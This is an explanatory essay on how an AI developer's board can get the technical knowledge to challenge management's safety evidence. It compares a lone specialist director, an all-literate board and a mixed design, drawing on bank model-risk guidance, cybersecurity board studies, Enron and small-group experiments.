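# One technical expert on an AI company's board, or technical literacy across the board?

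## What are the two ways of putting technical knowledge on a board?

A board of directors has final authority over a company's management. In most companies the shareholders elect it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets the pay of senior managers, and approves decisions too large for management to make alone, such as a merger or the launch of a risky product. Management runs the company, while directors meet a handful of times a year, read what management sends them, ask questions and vote.

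Some decisions that reach the board of an advanced AI company depend on technical evidence, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release. Management will usually think it is and will have a document to support that view, so someone on the board has to judge whether the document is sound. The company can appoint one technical specialist and let the other directors rely on that person, or it can make sure that most or all of its directors understand the technology well enough to question management themselves.

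### Why directors know so little at first hand

Most boards have both executives, typically the chief executive and perhaps one or two others, and outside directors, who hold no job in the company (in Britain they are called non-executives). An executive who sits on the board is partly checking their own work, which the Good Governance Institute's *A guide to constructive challenge* describes as a conflict between involvement and scrutiny. Outside directors avoid that conflict, but they know less about the company because they have other careers and see it for only a few days at a time.

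Directors get most of their information from a package of papers before each meeting. The consultancy Treliant, in *Governance Setting the Stage for Credible Challenge*, recommends sending the package early and including "just the right amount of detail". That is sensible advice, but management normally decides what the right amount is. After the 2008 financial crisis, the accountants' body ACCA warned in *A Risk Challenge Culture* that directors often lack training in risk and "may receive unduly optimistic risk reporting". This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the papers have usually spent months on the project and believe in it.

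Boards also divide their work among committees, such as audit, pay and risk. A committee examines the details, and the full board uses its findings in wider decisions. This saves time, but directors outside the committee then rely on its members, who in turn rely on management. Directors can bypass management by hiring an adviser or talking to lower-level staff, but only if they know there is something to ask about.

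### A release decision

Suppose an AI developer has nine directors, five of whom form a safety committee. The committee examines technical evidence and makes a recommendation, and the full board decides. The company has already set a threshold for one dangerous capability. If a model could give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company would not release it without much stronger safeguards. The company's own researchers have now tested a newly finished model, and their safety report concludes that it falls below the threshold. On that evidence, management asks for approval to release the model.

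A board most needs to be alert when making this kind of decision. EY consultants, writing about boards in general, start with approvals that would significantly change an organisation's risks, including approvals of new products.

The conclusion "below the threshold" depends on several steps. The researchers chose tasks to stand in for the real danger, tried to get the model to perform them, scored the results and compared the score with the threshold. Suppose they gave the model one attempt at each task and no outside tools, while a determined misuser could try a hundred times with every tool available. The score would be accurate for the test but would understate the danger, and only a reader who knew to check the appendix would find out how the test was run.

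### Three levels of knowledge

A specialist director has working professional knowledge of AI research, AI safety or a closely related technical field. This director notices the number of attempts in the appendix because they have run similar tests and seen how much a score can change when the model gets more tries. They can then tell the committee which further test would settle the matter and what result would put the model over the threshold.

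A literate director can follow technical evidence, ask follow-up questions and tell a good answer from an evasive one, but could not produce the evidence. This director can trace the argument from tasks to score to conclusion. They may well miss the line about single attempts, but they are quite likely to ask how hard the researchers tried to make the model succeed. If the head of safety replies that the team followed its standard procedure, the director notices that this does not answer the question and asks again. The second question is the real test of literacy because it depends on having understood the reply, whereas anyone can read out a good first question that somebody else has drafted.

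A lay director can judge technical claims only by the credibility of the person making them. The director can ask who ran the tests, whether the head of safety has been right before, and whether anyone outside the company has looked at the work. These questions are reasonable, and people ask similar ones when they choose a surgeon, but the answers could all be reassuring even when the claim is flawed.

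The labels describe how well a director can assess technical evidence, not general ability. A retired judge may be a lay director when the board reviews a safety report and its most capable member when the company faces a lawsuit. A software executive who has never worked on AI models might be literate without being a specialist, but every specialist is also literate under these definitions. The boundaries between levels are blurred, and a director's level can change as the field advances.

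### What counts as effective challenge

Good questions do little good if nothing can change as a result. Codes of conduct for boards tend to cover this point only briefly. The UK Corporate Governance Code, for example, advises non-executives to "provide constructive challenge", as Cameron and Gill (2024) note in *The impact of board relationships*. The supervision of American banks provides a fuller account.

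Banks rely heavily on statistical models, for instance to estimate how many borrowers will default. In April 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which told banks how to manage the risk that such models are wrong. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the guidance defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

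Incentives are stronger when the critics are separate from the people who built the model, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence is the technical knowledge and modelling skill needed to critique the model. Influence is the power to get the findings acted on, which the supervisors said comes from formal authority, stature in the organisation and backing from higher up.

The idea also applies to an AI developer, where the safety test, rather than the AI system, corresponds to the bank's model. The test turns the system's behaviour into an estimate of danger, and management acts on that estimate. The Federal Reserve and OCC named two main ways a model can do harm. It can contain fundamental errors, or people can use a sound model for a purpose it does not fit. The imagined safety report has the second flaw. Its score correctly records what the AI does in one attempt,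 but management offers it as proof of what a persistent misuser could get out of the system.

The supervisors also pointed out that people who use a model seldom challenge a result that works to their advantage, and may come to believe the risk is low simply because the results look favourable. Managers with a launch date are in that position when a result lets them launch. Outside directors are better placed to doubt it, though those with large shareholdings may be less detached. Members of the safety committee have formal authority because they have votes. But a specialist who sees the flaw and cannot persuade anyone else has competence without influence, and on the supervisors' account that is not effective challenge.

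Applying the term "effective challenge" to directors stretches it. In the 2011 scheme a bank's board was ultimately responsible but generally delegated the work, and senior management had the duty of "ensuring effective challenge". Directors received regular reports, kept the level of risk within their tolerance and ordered changes where needed. Below them, trained staff examined the models, and internal auditors checked that they did so. No board could do all that in a few meetings a year. It is fair to ask directors to find out whether somebody competent has done it, and to act if nobody has. For a board, then, effective challenge means that informed and independent people ask questions that can change what management does.

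### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC rescinded its own copy of the old guidance the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies kept effective challenge but replaced the "objective, informed parties" of 2011 with "objective experts" in 2026, who need expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to bring about change. A literate director is surely an informed party but probably not an expert. On a strict reading, the 2026 wording would mean that a board without a specialist cannot supply effective challenge by itself, however good its questions. The 2011 wording leaves somewhat more room, although the supervisors already tied competence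 to technical skill. It is the better definition to borrow for boards, if only because it leaves open whether literate directors are enough.

In other respects the new guidance is weaker. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They dropped the old passage on the duties of boards. They also left out generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), saying that both are new and changing fast.

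The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework covers banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI, and lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among its sixteen components (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and treats some principles for managing older models as possibly instructive for AI. Under the framework, boards and senior managers "may" set an appetite for AI risk and receive information on important uses.

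All of these documents concern banks that use models. A company that develops AI has no duty under any of them, so for its board, effective challenge is a standard borrowed from banking and has no legal force.

### Two pure designs and a mixture

On the nine-member board, the lone-specialist design means one specialist, with a seat on the safety committee, and eight lay directors. In the all-literate design every one of the nine is literate and none is a specialist. The mixed design also has nine literate directors, but some of them are specialists as well. (Nine lay directors would be a fourth possibility, but not a serious contender, since researchers have found that boards without relevant expertise tend to oversee in a largely symbolic way.)

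The case for a single expert rests on depth of knowledge. Some flaws are visible only to someone who has done the technical work, and the single-attempt test may be one of them. Eight intelligent directors without that experience could discuss the safety report all afternoon without reaching the appendix, which an expert would get to within an hour. Appointing one expert also leaves eight seats for people who understand law, finance, security or government, all of which an AI developer needs, and the company has to find only one person from a small pool. Directors already divide work this way on other subjects, and nobody expects each of them to be able to draft a contract.

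Supporters of the all-literate design would answer that after the specialist finds a flaw, the other directors still have to judge whether the specialist is right. Under the lone-specialist design, if the specialist says the test is inadequate and the head of safety says it is fine, the other eight directors can choose between them only by reputation. Literate directors can weigh the two arguments. Because several of them can question management, management cannot satisfy the board by satisfying one person, and the board keeps its ability to question if any one director leaves. On this view, a board can hire experts when it needs deeper knowledge. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed banks to bring in outside experts to check models, provided that a designated person inside the bank could understand and evaluate their work. Literate directors, unlike lay directors, could plausibly do that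 for an outside review of the safety report.

That argument is also weak in its reliance on a hired expert. Somebody must decide that a review is necessary, choose the reviewer and set the questions, and a board with no specialist may accept the safety report because nothing in it looks odd. The mixed design seems best for this problem. A specialist notices the single attempts and names the missing test. The literate directors understand why it matters, ask the head of safety about it in their own words, and can tell whether the reply meets the objection. They can also tell when the specialist is wrong or is pressing a favourite theory, which lay colleagues could hardly do. If there are two or more specialists and they disagree, the rest of the board can follow the disagreement and learn from it.

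The mixed design is also the hardest of the three to put in place. It needs more of the scarce specialists than the lone-specialist design does, and it requires the other directors to spend years learning, as the all-literate design does. A company would have reason to choose it only if one specialist, or nine literate directors, would miss or mishandle something that a mixed board would handle well.

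## Does a board need a technical specialist at all?

Specialists are scarce and a board has few seats, so a company will want to know whether its directors would do noticeably worse without a specialist. It isn't obvious that they would. Directors with no technical training routinely oversee technical matters, and many think they do it well. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether they are right comes from cybersecurity. Like AI safety, cybersecurity is technical and changes fast, its failures can be ruinous, and boards became responsible for it before many directors knew much about it.

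### A study of boards and the people who brief them

For *Inexpert Supervision* (2026), Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 company directors about how their boards oversee cybersecurity. Five were experts, meaning that they had held jobs with direct responsibility for it. The researchers also interviewed 11 executives in charge of security at their companies and 7 senior consultants, all of whom deal with boards. Most of the executives were chief information security officers, or security chiefs for short. It made sense to interview them too, because directors are unlikely to volunteer that they can't follow their own briefings.

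The researchers conducted 41 interviews, including second interviews with three people, and the average interview lasted 50 minutes. All three researchers independently coded every interview, and they kept recruiting participants until further interviews produced no new themes.

They also checked how common expert directors are by examining the proxy statements, which tell shareholders about the directors they are voting on, of 1,000 companies drawn at random from an index of about 3,000 American listed companies. In that count, which dates from 2020, only 14.7% of the companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related experience, while all of them disclosed a financial expert. The US directors' association reports in NACD's *Principle Three* (2026) that 86% of the Fortune 100 list cybersecurity as a skill they seek or mention it in at least one director's biography. That figure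 is far higher, but it covers only the very largest companies, and a mention in a biography is a loose test.

Lowry and colleagues asked when oversight is substantive and when it is symbolic. Substantive oversight is an independent check that could find a problem and get it fixed. In symbolic oversight, directors follow accepted procedures, such as receiving a report and asking about it, without learning enough to catch many problems.

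Agency theory predicts that boards will monitor managers closely, and have the knowledge to do so, because managers' interests differ from shareholders'. Institutional theory instead predicts that organisations unsure what works will copy whatever regulators, competitors and professional bodies regard as proper. The researchers concluded that which theory fits depends largely on a board's expertise. Boards with expertise behaved more as agency theory predicts, while those without it tended to copy good practice without getting the benefit.

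*The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes symbolic oversight by directors who were trying hard and thought it was working. Earlier researchers had often treated symbolic oversight as a show for outsiders.

### Questions without a second question

Expert and non-expert directors did much the same things. They received the security chief's report annually, quarterly or every two months and asked questions about it. Most of the experts in the study, whether directors, executives or consultants, said that boards without expertise tended to ask superficial questions ("How are we doing?") or reactive ones ("Could that happen to us?"). Several security chiefs noticed that boards asked more questions after a well-publicised breach at another company, and some participants said the interest later faded.

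One expert director complained that colleagues took their questions from lists issued by professional groups without really understanding them. A consultant told the researchers that the follow-up questions, from the second to the fifth, are the ones that matter. Another expert director described briefings that are "a dialogue of the deaf", where everyone nods and thanks the speaker but nobody has understood.

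Expert and non-expert directors disagreed about whether expertise substantially affects the questions a director asks. All five expert directors thought it does, as did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers could classify. Eight of 13 non-expert directors thought it does not, including one who served alongside an expert and had noticed no difference between the expert's questions and anyone else's.

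That last observation is hard to weigh, because people who can't judge the answer are poorly placed to judge the question, and experts have an obvious interest in believing that expertise matters. The security chiefs are probably the best witnesses, since a knowledgeable director makes their meetings harder, though they too may hope that such a director will argue for a bigger security budget.

### What two directors did with extra time

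Some directors did more than their formal duties required, which Lowry and colleagues call "stepping up". Two of them make a useful comparison.

The first expert ran the IT department of another company and asked the board for an independent review of its own company's security. The other directors asked what the worry was, and the expert replied that there was no way to know without a review. The review went ahead. The company's security chief later compared the experience to a kick that had done the team good, and told the researchers that without this director the review would not have happened and the company might never have adopted its current method for rating how well developed its security was.

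The second director had no security background but volunteered to meet the company's head of IT and its security chief every two months to go through the details. The director found the meetings overwhelming, and the head of IT said they amounted to "three-to-four hours of training" for the director and did nothing immediate for the company's security. Lowry and colleagues accept that the training might lead to better oversight later. But it took up the time of the people doing the work, and making nine directors literate this way would take several times as much.

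The first director needed no rare knowledge to request an independent review, because anyone can ask for one. But the director's expertise seems to be why they were convinced that a review was worth having before anything had gone wrong.

Lowry and colleagues give a more drastic example in their online appendix. An expert director questioned a security chief and found that the chief concentrated on keeping intruders out and gave too little thought to what would happen once they were in. The company replaced the chief. The director doubted that the board would otherwise have known to do so.

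### When the executive coaches the board

Directors who don't understand security have to learn about it from someone, and the security chief is the most readily available teacher. Nearly all the security chiefs in the study described efforts to educate their boards, often with a beginner's course during regular meetings. This isn't wrong in itself, since directors learn about most of a company's business from its managers.

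But the coaching often went well beyond teaching. One security chief showed the board a standard framework and said a good security programme should look like it. Another told directors how advanced the company's security ought to be, which is a strategic decision about how much risk to accept. A third steered the board towards a particular kind of audit because, the chief said, the directors didn't know what they were asking for. Security chiefs also helped decide what went into the reports. One found an article called "The Top 10 Questions Boards Should Ask CISOs", filled in the answers and gave it to the directors before they had asked anything.

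Lowry and colleagues call it circular governance when the managers a board is supposed to oversee set the questions, the standards and the measures. The standards may well be fair, but the board can no longer learn much from good results against them.

Other researchers who had found managers controlling their own oversight usually traced it to powerful chief executives or to their friendships with directors. Security chiefs have much less power. They typically sit two or more levels below the chief executive and often struggle for standing among senior managers. They ended up steering the board because they understood security and the directors did not. At an AI developer, the chief executive may have both power and technical knowledge, so the problem could easily be worse.

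In the imagined release decision, the company's own researchers ran the safety test. If management also proposed the danger threshold and taught the directors to read the report, a unanimous vote to release would add very little to management's opinion.

The expert directors in the study depended less on coaching. They already had an idea of what a good programme looks like and which measures they wanted to see. One security executive said that presenters have to prepare more when there is an expert on the board, but another worried that expert directors get too involved and use up the security team's time.

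### Filtered reports

A security chief can also mislead a board by leaving things out. One chief in the study described working under a former head of IT whose standing instruction was to present performance in the best possible light, so the board heard that everything was on track when it wasn't. The next head of IT refused to show the board measures that made security spending look inefficient.

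More of the non-expert directors dismissed the concern about filtering than shared it. One likened security chiefs to internal auditors, who have no wish to hide things. Four of the five expert directors were concerned about filtering, and the fifth had mixed views. Twelve of the 16 executives and consultants were also concerned, and some of them would have been describing their own profession.

The researchers then surveyed another 33 security chiefs, asking what percentage of security chiefs in general filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40%, and only one person answered zero. These answers are guesses about peers, which researchers often ask for when the behaviour is embarrassing to admit, so they don't measure how many reports are filtered. Only 2% of those invited replied, and people with a grievance may have been keener to answer.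 Still, the survey suggests that security chiefs regard filtering as fairly ordinary, which is not what most non-expert directors believed.

Several participants said that an expert can spot a filtered report. An executive explained in the appendix that an expert notices when a presentation leaves out something it should include. That is plausible, and the single-attempt safety test requires that kind of noticing. But the evidence is testimony, because nobody gave expert and non-expert directors the same doctored report to see who caught the omission.

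### The case for judgment

Many non-expert directors replied that the company should employ experts and the board should judge whether they are doing a good job. "We're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business," one of them said. On this view, broad experience is more useful for that than technical depth. A former security chief might have little to offer on anything else, and someone who was an expert five years ago may not be one now, whereas the board can always hire consultants.

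The American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), came to a similar view. In 2022 it proposed that companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise. Of the 83 comment letters that discussed the idea, Lowry and colleagues counted 48 against and 27 in favour. The SEC (2023) dropped this requirement from its final rules, which require companies to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk. *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that the commission accepted that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee cybersecurity effectively.

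Proudfoot and Madnick make the best recent argument against recruiting specialists in the Harvard Business Review (2026), drawing on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives. They agree that boards lack expertise, citing a study in which only 16 of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees had relevant practical experience. But they call recruiting more experts the "wrong use of time and effort". Even a director who worked in technology and lived in Silicon Valley told them it was hard to keep up. They think boards should concentrate on choosing and supervising excellent security executives, whom directors can watch during a real or simulated attack and replace if they perform badly.

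This view has considerable merit. Many directors have spent their careers hiring and firing senior people, and a drill produces evidence that a lay director can understand. The board of an AI developer could hold one too, for instance by having staff practise withdrawing a model after release. That would show whether managers act quickly and explain themselves clearly, but not whether the biological-weapons test gave the model enough attempts. Proudfoot and Madnick also want directors to judge how clear and accessible the briefings are, but a consultant in the Virginia Tech study had seen talented security chiefs use charm to reassure boards while things were going badly.

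Another proposal is to make every director technically literate without requiring deep expertise. Two executives of a security company argue in NACD's *Why Boards Need Collective Cybersecurity Literacy* that directors should insist on hearing about cyber risk in business terms, such as lost revenue and time to recover. Directors would understand more, but managers would do the translating and could deliberately leave something out. NACD's own handbook leaves open whether a given board should add an expert, but warns that committees and procedures "remain hollow" without enough expertise to challenge management's technical assumptions.

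The non-expert directors' confidence is a problem for the judgment argument. Eight of 15 said that effective oversight did not require expertise. None of the five expert directors agreed, and only one of 16 executives and consultants did. In one interview, a non-expert director couldn't see how an expert on the board would improve oversight. The company's security chief, whom the director had invited to join, said that an expert would make oversight deeper and more structured.

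A board's belief that it can manage without a specialist is weak evidence that it can. Directors who think they already oversee security well have no reason to look for help, so Lowry and colleagues infer that stronger incentives, such as a greater fear of lawsuits, would change little. Confidence doesn't prove these directors wrong, however, and five of the non-expert directors did think expertise was necessary.

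### What a specialist saves the board

In *Expert Directors* (2019), Edwards, a legal scholar, gives an economic reason for appointing a specialist. Directors have to spend time and effort gathering information and making sense of it, which Edwards calls information costs. These costs are highest when a risk is hard to quantify and possibly catastrophic, and when ordinary business experience is not enough to tell whether managers are handling it reasonably. An expert director has already put in most of that time and effort through years of training and work.

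Plenty of risks don't meet these conditions. Companies often make their accountants take holidays so that someone else handles the books for a while and can spot any embezzlement. Any director can understand the rule and ask whether everyone took a holiday last year. By contrast, when Apple decided to open its own shops, its directors knew little about retail and could not easily estimate the risk. In 1999 the company added the chief executive of the clothing chain Gap to its board.

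Releasing a dangerous AI model meets both conditions. Catastrophes are too rare to provide good data, and a career in business is little help in deciding how many attempts a model should get at a test. The board also can't simply pay managers to be careful. Edwards points out that boards can reward managers for profits but can't measure a disaster that didn't happen.

Accounting provides some evidence on whether expert directors improve results. Edwards cites an analysis that pooled 90 studies and found that having financial experts on audit committees was associated overall with higher-quality reported earnings. The individual studies had mixed results, and the association may exist because well-run companies choose better directors.

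Edwards expects the specialist to pass knowledge on, so that the whole board learns with less time and effort than it could alone. If the other directors do learn, the board moves towards the mixed design. But they could also save time by taking the specialist's word for everything, a danger Edwards acknowledges, and the boards that checked least would then save the most time.

### How far the evidence reaches

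The Virginia Tech researchers did not interview a random sample. They used snowball sampling, in which each participant can lead to others, and busy directors with nothing to say about cybersecurity had little reason to take part. Only five of the directors interviewed were experts. The researchers recorded what people thought of their boards but did not test whether companies with expert directors suffered fewer breaches. Critics of expert directors have no better evidence on that point. *Recommendations for Advancing Cybersecurity Governance in the Boardroom* (Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues, 2026) is also based on interviews, with 42 directors, advisers and executives.

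Security is a more settled field than AI safety, with established frameworks and a large market for outside reviews. In a less settled field, a board without expertise has fewer standards to rely on, so a specialist is more valuable, but any one specialist is also more likely to be wrong. The researchers suggest on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that others study boards' oversight of AI in a similar way, but they did not study it themselves.

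Another difficulty is that the research divided directors into experts and non-experts, with no separate group for literate directors. Many of the non-experts seem to have been lay directors, though some had taken courses or run technology companies. Several experts doubted that short courses were enough, and some warned that general experience of technology is no substitute for experience of security. These doubts count against relying on quick training to make a board literate, but they do not show how nine directors with years of serious study would perform.

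The interviews are fairly good evidence that one specialist is better than none. In the clearest examples, a single specialist pressed for the review or asked the questions that exposed a weak executive, and non-specialist colleagues at least allowed it. Lowry and colleagues did not try to find the best number of specialists, and Edwards takes no position on it either.

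## Why do other directors defer to a lone specialist?

A specialist can find a flaw that eight lay colleagues would miss, but those colleagues may well do less once the specialist arrives, which would reduce what the board gains. Deference means accepting another person's judgment instead of forming one's own. Directors can come to defer through a series of sensible steps, without being lazy or cowardly, so telling them to be braver is unlikely to prevent it.

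### How nine votes become one opinion

Suppose the same nine-member board has eight lay directors and one specialist, who sits on the safety committee. This time the specialist has spent a career making models more reliable but has never tested one for biological risk. In its safety report, management rates the new model below the threshold for biological weapons. The specialist reads the report, passes over the line in the appendix about single attempts, and tells the committee that the work looks solid.

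One of the lay directors, a former finance minister, has a vague worry that the researchers didn't try very hard to make the model succeed. But the specialist sounds sure and knows far more about AI, so the minister decides the worry is probably misplaced. Most people treat a doctor's opinion the same way, and they are usually right to.

The minister could check only by learning enough about testing to argue with someone who has worked in the field for years. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) points out that opposing an expert takes a large investment, starting with study time that directors often lack. A weekend of reading would probably neither ease the minister's worry nor help the minister explain it.

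Responsibility for technical questions also seems to pass to the specialist. The company recruited the specialist to deal with them, so a colleague who spends half an hour pressing the head of safety may appear to be slighting the specialist. American courts still hold the whole board to a duty of oversight, and directors can't hand that duty to whichever of them knows most, but this is easy to forget when the specialist looks satisfied.

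After a few meetings like this, the other directors stop preparing for safety votes. If the board will vote with the specialist whatever the minister thinks, the minister will do more good by reading the accounts. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but the minister then knows less about safety at the next meeting and has even more reason to defer.

The minutes record nine votes for release, but all nine rest on one specialist's reading of one document, so together they are only as reliable as that person. The specialist may not realise this, because eight intelligent people heard the assessment and raised no objection, which feels like confirmation. The board has treated a remark that meant "I didn't notice anything wrong" as a clearance.

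### What recruiters and practitioners have seen

Shapira and Nili, two law professors, attribute this deference to authority bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the opinion of a perceived authority. They argue that adding an expert on a subject can worsen the board's discussion of it. The danger is greatest when directors have little confidence in their own understanding and believe someone else in the room knows far more. Surveys suggest that many directors are in that position, since they describe themselves as overwhelmed by their newer environmental and social duties.

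The professors held long, open-ended interviews with members of nomination committees, which choose new directors, and with the search consultants who help them. Interviewees repeatedly raised overreliance on experts unprompted, usually citing cybersecurity. "I don't think you can let that director drive the conversation," one of them said. On this account, once a board has a security expert, the other members gather less information and become less sceptical.

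This evidence is fairly thin. Shapira and Nili cite two interviews for the point and qualify it with "or so the argument goes". Nobody measured how much directors read before and after an expert joined. Still, people who choose directors for a living are well placed to notice when an appointment changes how a board behaves.

One search consultant described the same problem from the specialist's side. Clients would praise a new director's contributions on marketing, then say they wished the director spoke up more when the board went through the accounts. The consultant thought many such directors had something to add but got nervous. If the technical specialist and the finance people each speak only about their own field, the board ends up relying on one person or group for each subject.

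Early in 2026, the two security-company executives who argued in NACD's magazine for making every director literate warned of what they called a "silo of one", in which having one knowledgeable director lets the rest disengage. In their account, when management presents a security briefing, the directors look around the room instead of working out what it means. If the expert nods, they feel reassured and move on to the next item.

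The scene is plausible, but the executives offer it as an illustration and don't say which board they saw it on. NACD states that the views are theirs alone. Their employer, Rubrik, is a security company that gives NACD money and benefits when every director takes an interest in security. A writer on NACD's blog had already raised the worry in 2022, complaining that many companies had created a seat for a security expert and expected that person "to know all and see all". Hepfer (2024), in *One CISO Can’t Fill Your Board’s Cybersecurity Gaps*, is happy for keener directors to lead discussions of security but warns against everyone else delegating both understanding and decisions to them.

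Hepfer also mentions that security may get only a few minutes in a board meeting that lasts for days. The safety of new models should take up far more of an AI developer's agenda, which ought to weaken deference by giving lay directors more reason to learn and more chances to watch the specialist at work. But the evidence on model safety is also harder to understand and less settled, which ought to strengthen deference. No study shows which effect is larger.

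### Southern Peru and Enron

Shapira and Nili support their argument with two well-known failures. In one, the directors of the mining company Southern Peru were considering a deal involving the company's largest shareholder. In 2011 a Delaware court found that the directors had blindly accepted "inscrutable" analyses from their financial adviser, Goldman Sachs. A prominent Delaware judge later suggested that they had deferred too much to the bank's expertise.

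Goldman Sachs was an outside adviser, so the case is weak evidence of how directors treat an expert colleague. But it suggests that a board of lay directors can't simply hire advisers to supply the knowledge it lacks.

The other case is Enron, the energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. The management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld suggested that many of its directors were financially sophisticated and that this encouraged the others to defer to them. That would be authority bias towards fellow directors, the kind that could lead a board to defer to a lone specialist.

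The public record supports only part of that reading. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found considerable expertise in accounting and complex finance on the 15-member board. It drew on interviews with 13 past and present directors and a review of more than 350 boxes of documents. The chairman of the audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. Another committee member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. Only one of the committee's six members seemed to have a limited grasp of complex accounting. An AI company's board with a similar spread of safety expertise would have the mixed design, with two specialists and three colleagues who could probably follow them.

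On 7 February 1999 the committee met in London for about 90 minutes. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the members a one-page table that rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. According to the lawyer for an Andersen partner who was there, the auditors also said that some practices were "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". No director objected, asked for a second opinion or demanded a more cautious approach. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

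Jaedicke later testified that he did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits. When the directors asked the auditors how they felt about the transactions, he said, "the usual expression was one of comfort". Although he was a professor of accounting and knew the accounting was new and complicated, he relied on reassurance from the firm that Enron paid to approve it.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Enron's board routinely relied on management and Andersen with little or no effort to verify what they said. The board's experts were therefore deferring to management and Andersen too. Sonnenfeld may also be right that the other directors deferred to the experts. Full board meetings generally lasted an hour or two, committee chairmen summarised their committees' work, and the directors could recall only two votes with any dissent in many years. But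 the investigators did not document lay directors deferring to expert ones.

Enron's board had several experts, so it is a poor example of what happens with only one. It is more worrying as an example of a board that had knowledge and didn't use it. Of the bank supervisors' three conditions for effective challenge, Enron's directors met the one for competence, but their incentives were doubtful. The company valued their pay in 2000 at about $350,000 each, more than twice the national average, and some had other financial ties to it. The directors blamed management for hiding the truth. The investigators agreed that management had done so in some instances, but found that much of what was wrong had been in plain view.

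Directors didn't need accounting expertise to see some of the problems at Enron. Three times, the board approved an arrangement that let the company's chief financial officer run private investment funds that did business with Enron. Any director could have asked whether he would put Enron's interests or the funds' first. Enron's audit committee chair already had accounting or financial expertise, which the Senate subcommittee that investigated the collapse recommended stock exchanges require of every audit committee chair.

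### The lone expert can also go unheard

When directors defer to a specialist, they hear what the specialist knows and accept it too readily. Experiments on small groups have found an almost opposite problem, in which a fact known to only one member never affects the decision.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts. Candidate A was the best, with eight attractive qualities, while B and C had four each. All three had four unattractive qualities.

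In some groups, every student read all the facts. In the others, the researchers gave each student all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Different students got different good points, so each group together had all the facts and could have pooled them by talking. The researchers also warned everyone that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 groups in which every member had read all the facts, but in 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions students already held, and afterwards they remembered more good things about the winning candidate.

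Stasser and Titus give two reasons why a fact that only one group member knows may not come up in discussion. People mention facts that support the view they already hold, and a fact that several people know has several chances to be mentioned. Suppose each member of a five-person safety committee has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all five know is missed only if all five stay silent, so its chance of coming up is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

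Students who stood alone fared even worse in the votes. In 25 of the groups, three students initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another, and the fourth student's choice never won. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts happened to start with at least two members who favoured A. This suggests that a lone specialist on a board might also fail to win a vote, but no student had a claim to know better than the others, as a specialist would.

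Sharing all the facts may not be enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job applicants and then had them read a discussion that revealed every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best applicant. If people who have already formed a preference can discount plain facts about a job applicant, directors who want to launch a product could also discount a warning about test design.

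### Announcing who the expert is

A specialist differs from a student with a stray fact because the other directors know the specialist has special knowledge. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested whether knowing this helps. Groups of three read a murder mystery and had to name the killer. Each member's version lacked some of the crucial clues, but the three versions together contained them all.

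When the researchers told everyone which member knew more about which suspect, the groups brought up more of the clues that only one person had and were more likely to name the right suspect. Privately telling members they would get extra information about a suspect had neither effect. Baumann and Bonner (2013) likewise report in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* that groups discuss information more thoroughly and weigh it better when all the members know who is expert in what.

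So making a specialist's expertise visible encourages deference, but it also helps the specialist to be heard. A company that tells its board what the specialist knows should get more out of them than one that hides the expertise to protect the other directors from authority bias. A precise description of the specialist's field would also have helped in the release decision. If the other directors had known that this expert had never tested a model for biological risk, they would have had a reason to seek a second opinion.

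The benefit depends on what the members are trying to do. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013) gave 48 groups of three French students a road accident to investigate. They announced expert roles in half of the groups. They told some groups to find the guilty person together, and told members of the others that it was important to be the first to propose the answer.

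In cooperative groups, the announcement raised the share of privately held clues that members mentioned from 83% to 93%. In competitive groups, that share was 63% without expert roles and 45% with them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Students with expert roles in competitive groups also thought less of their partners' competence. Nearly all the cooperative groups solved the case and nearly all the competitive ones failed, and the roles made no significant difference to these results.

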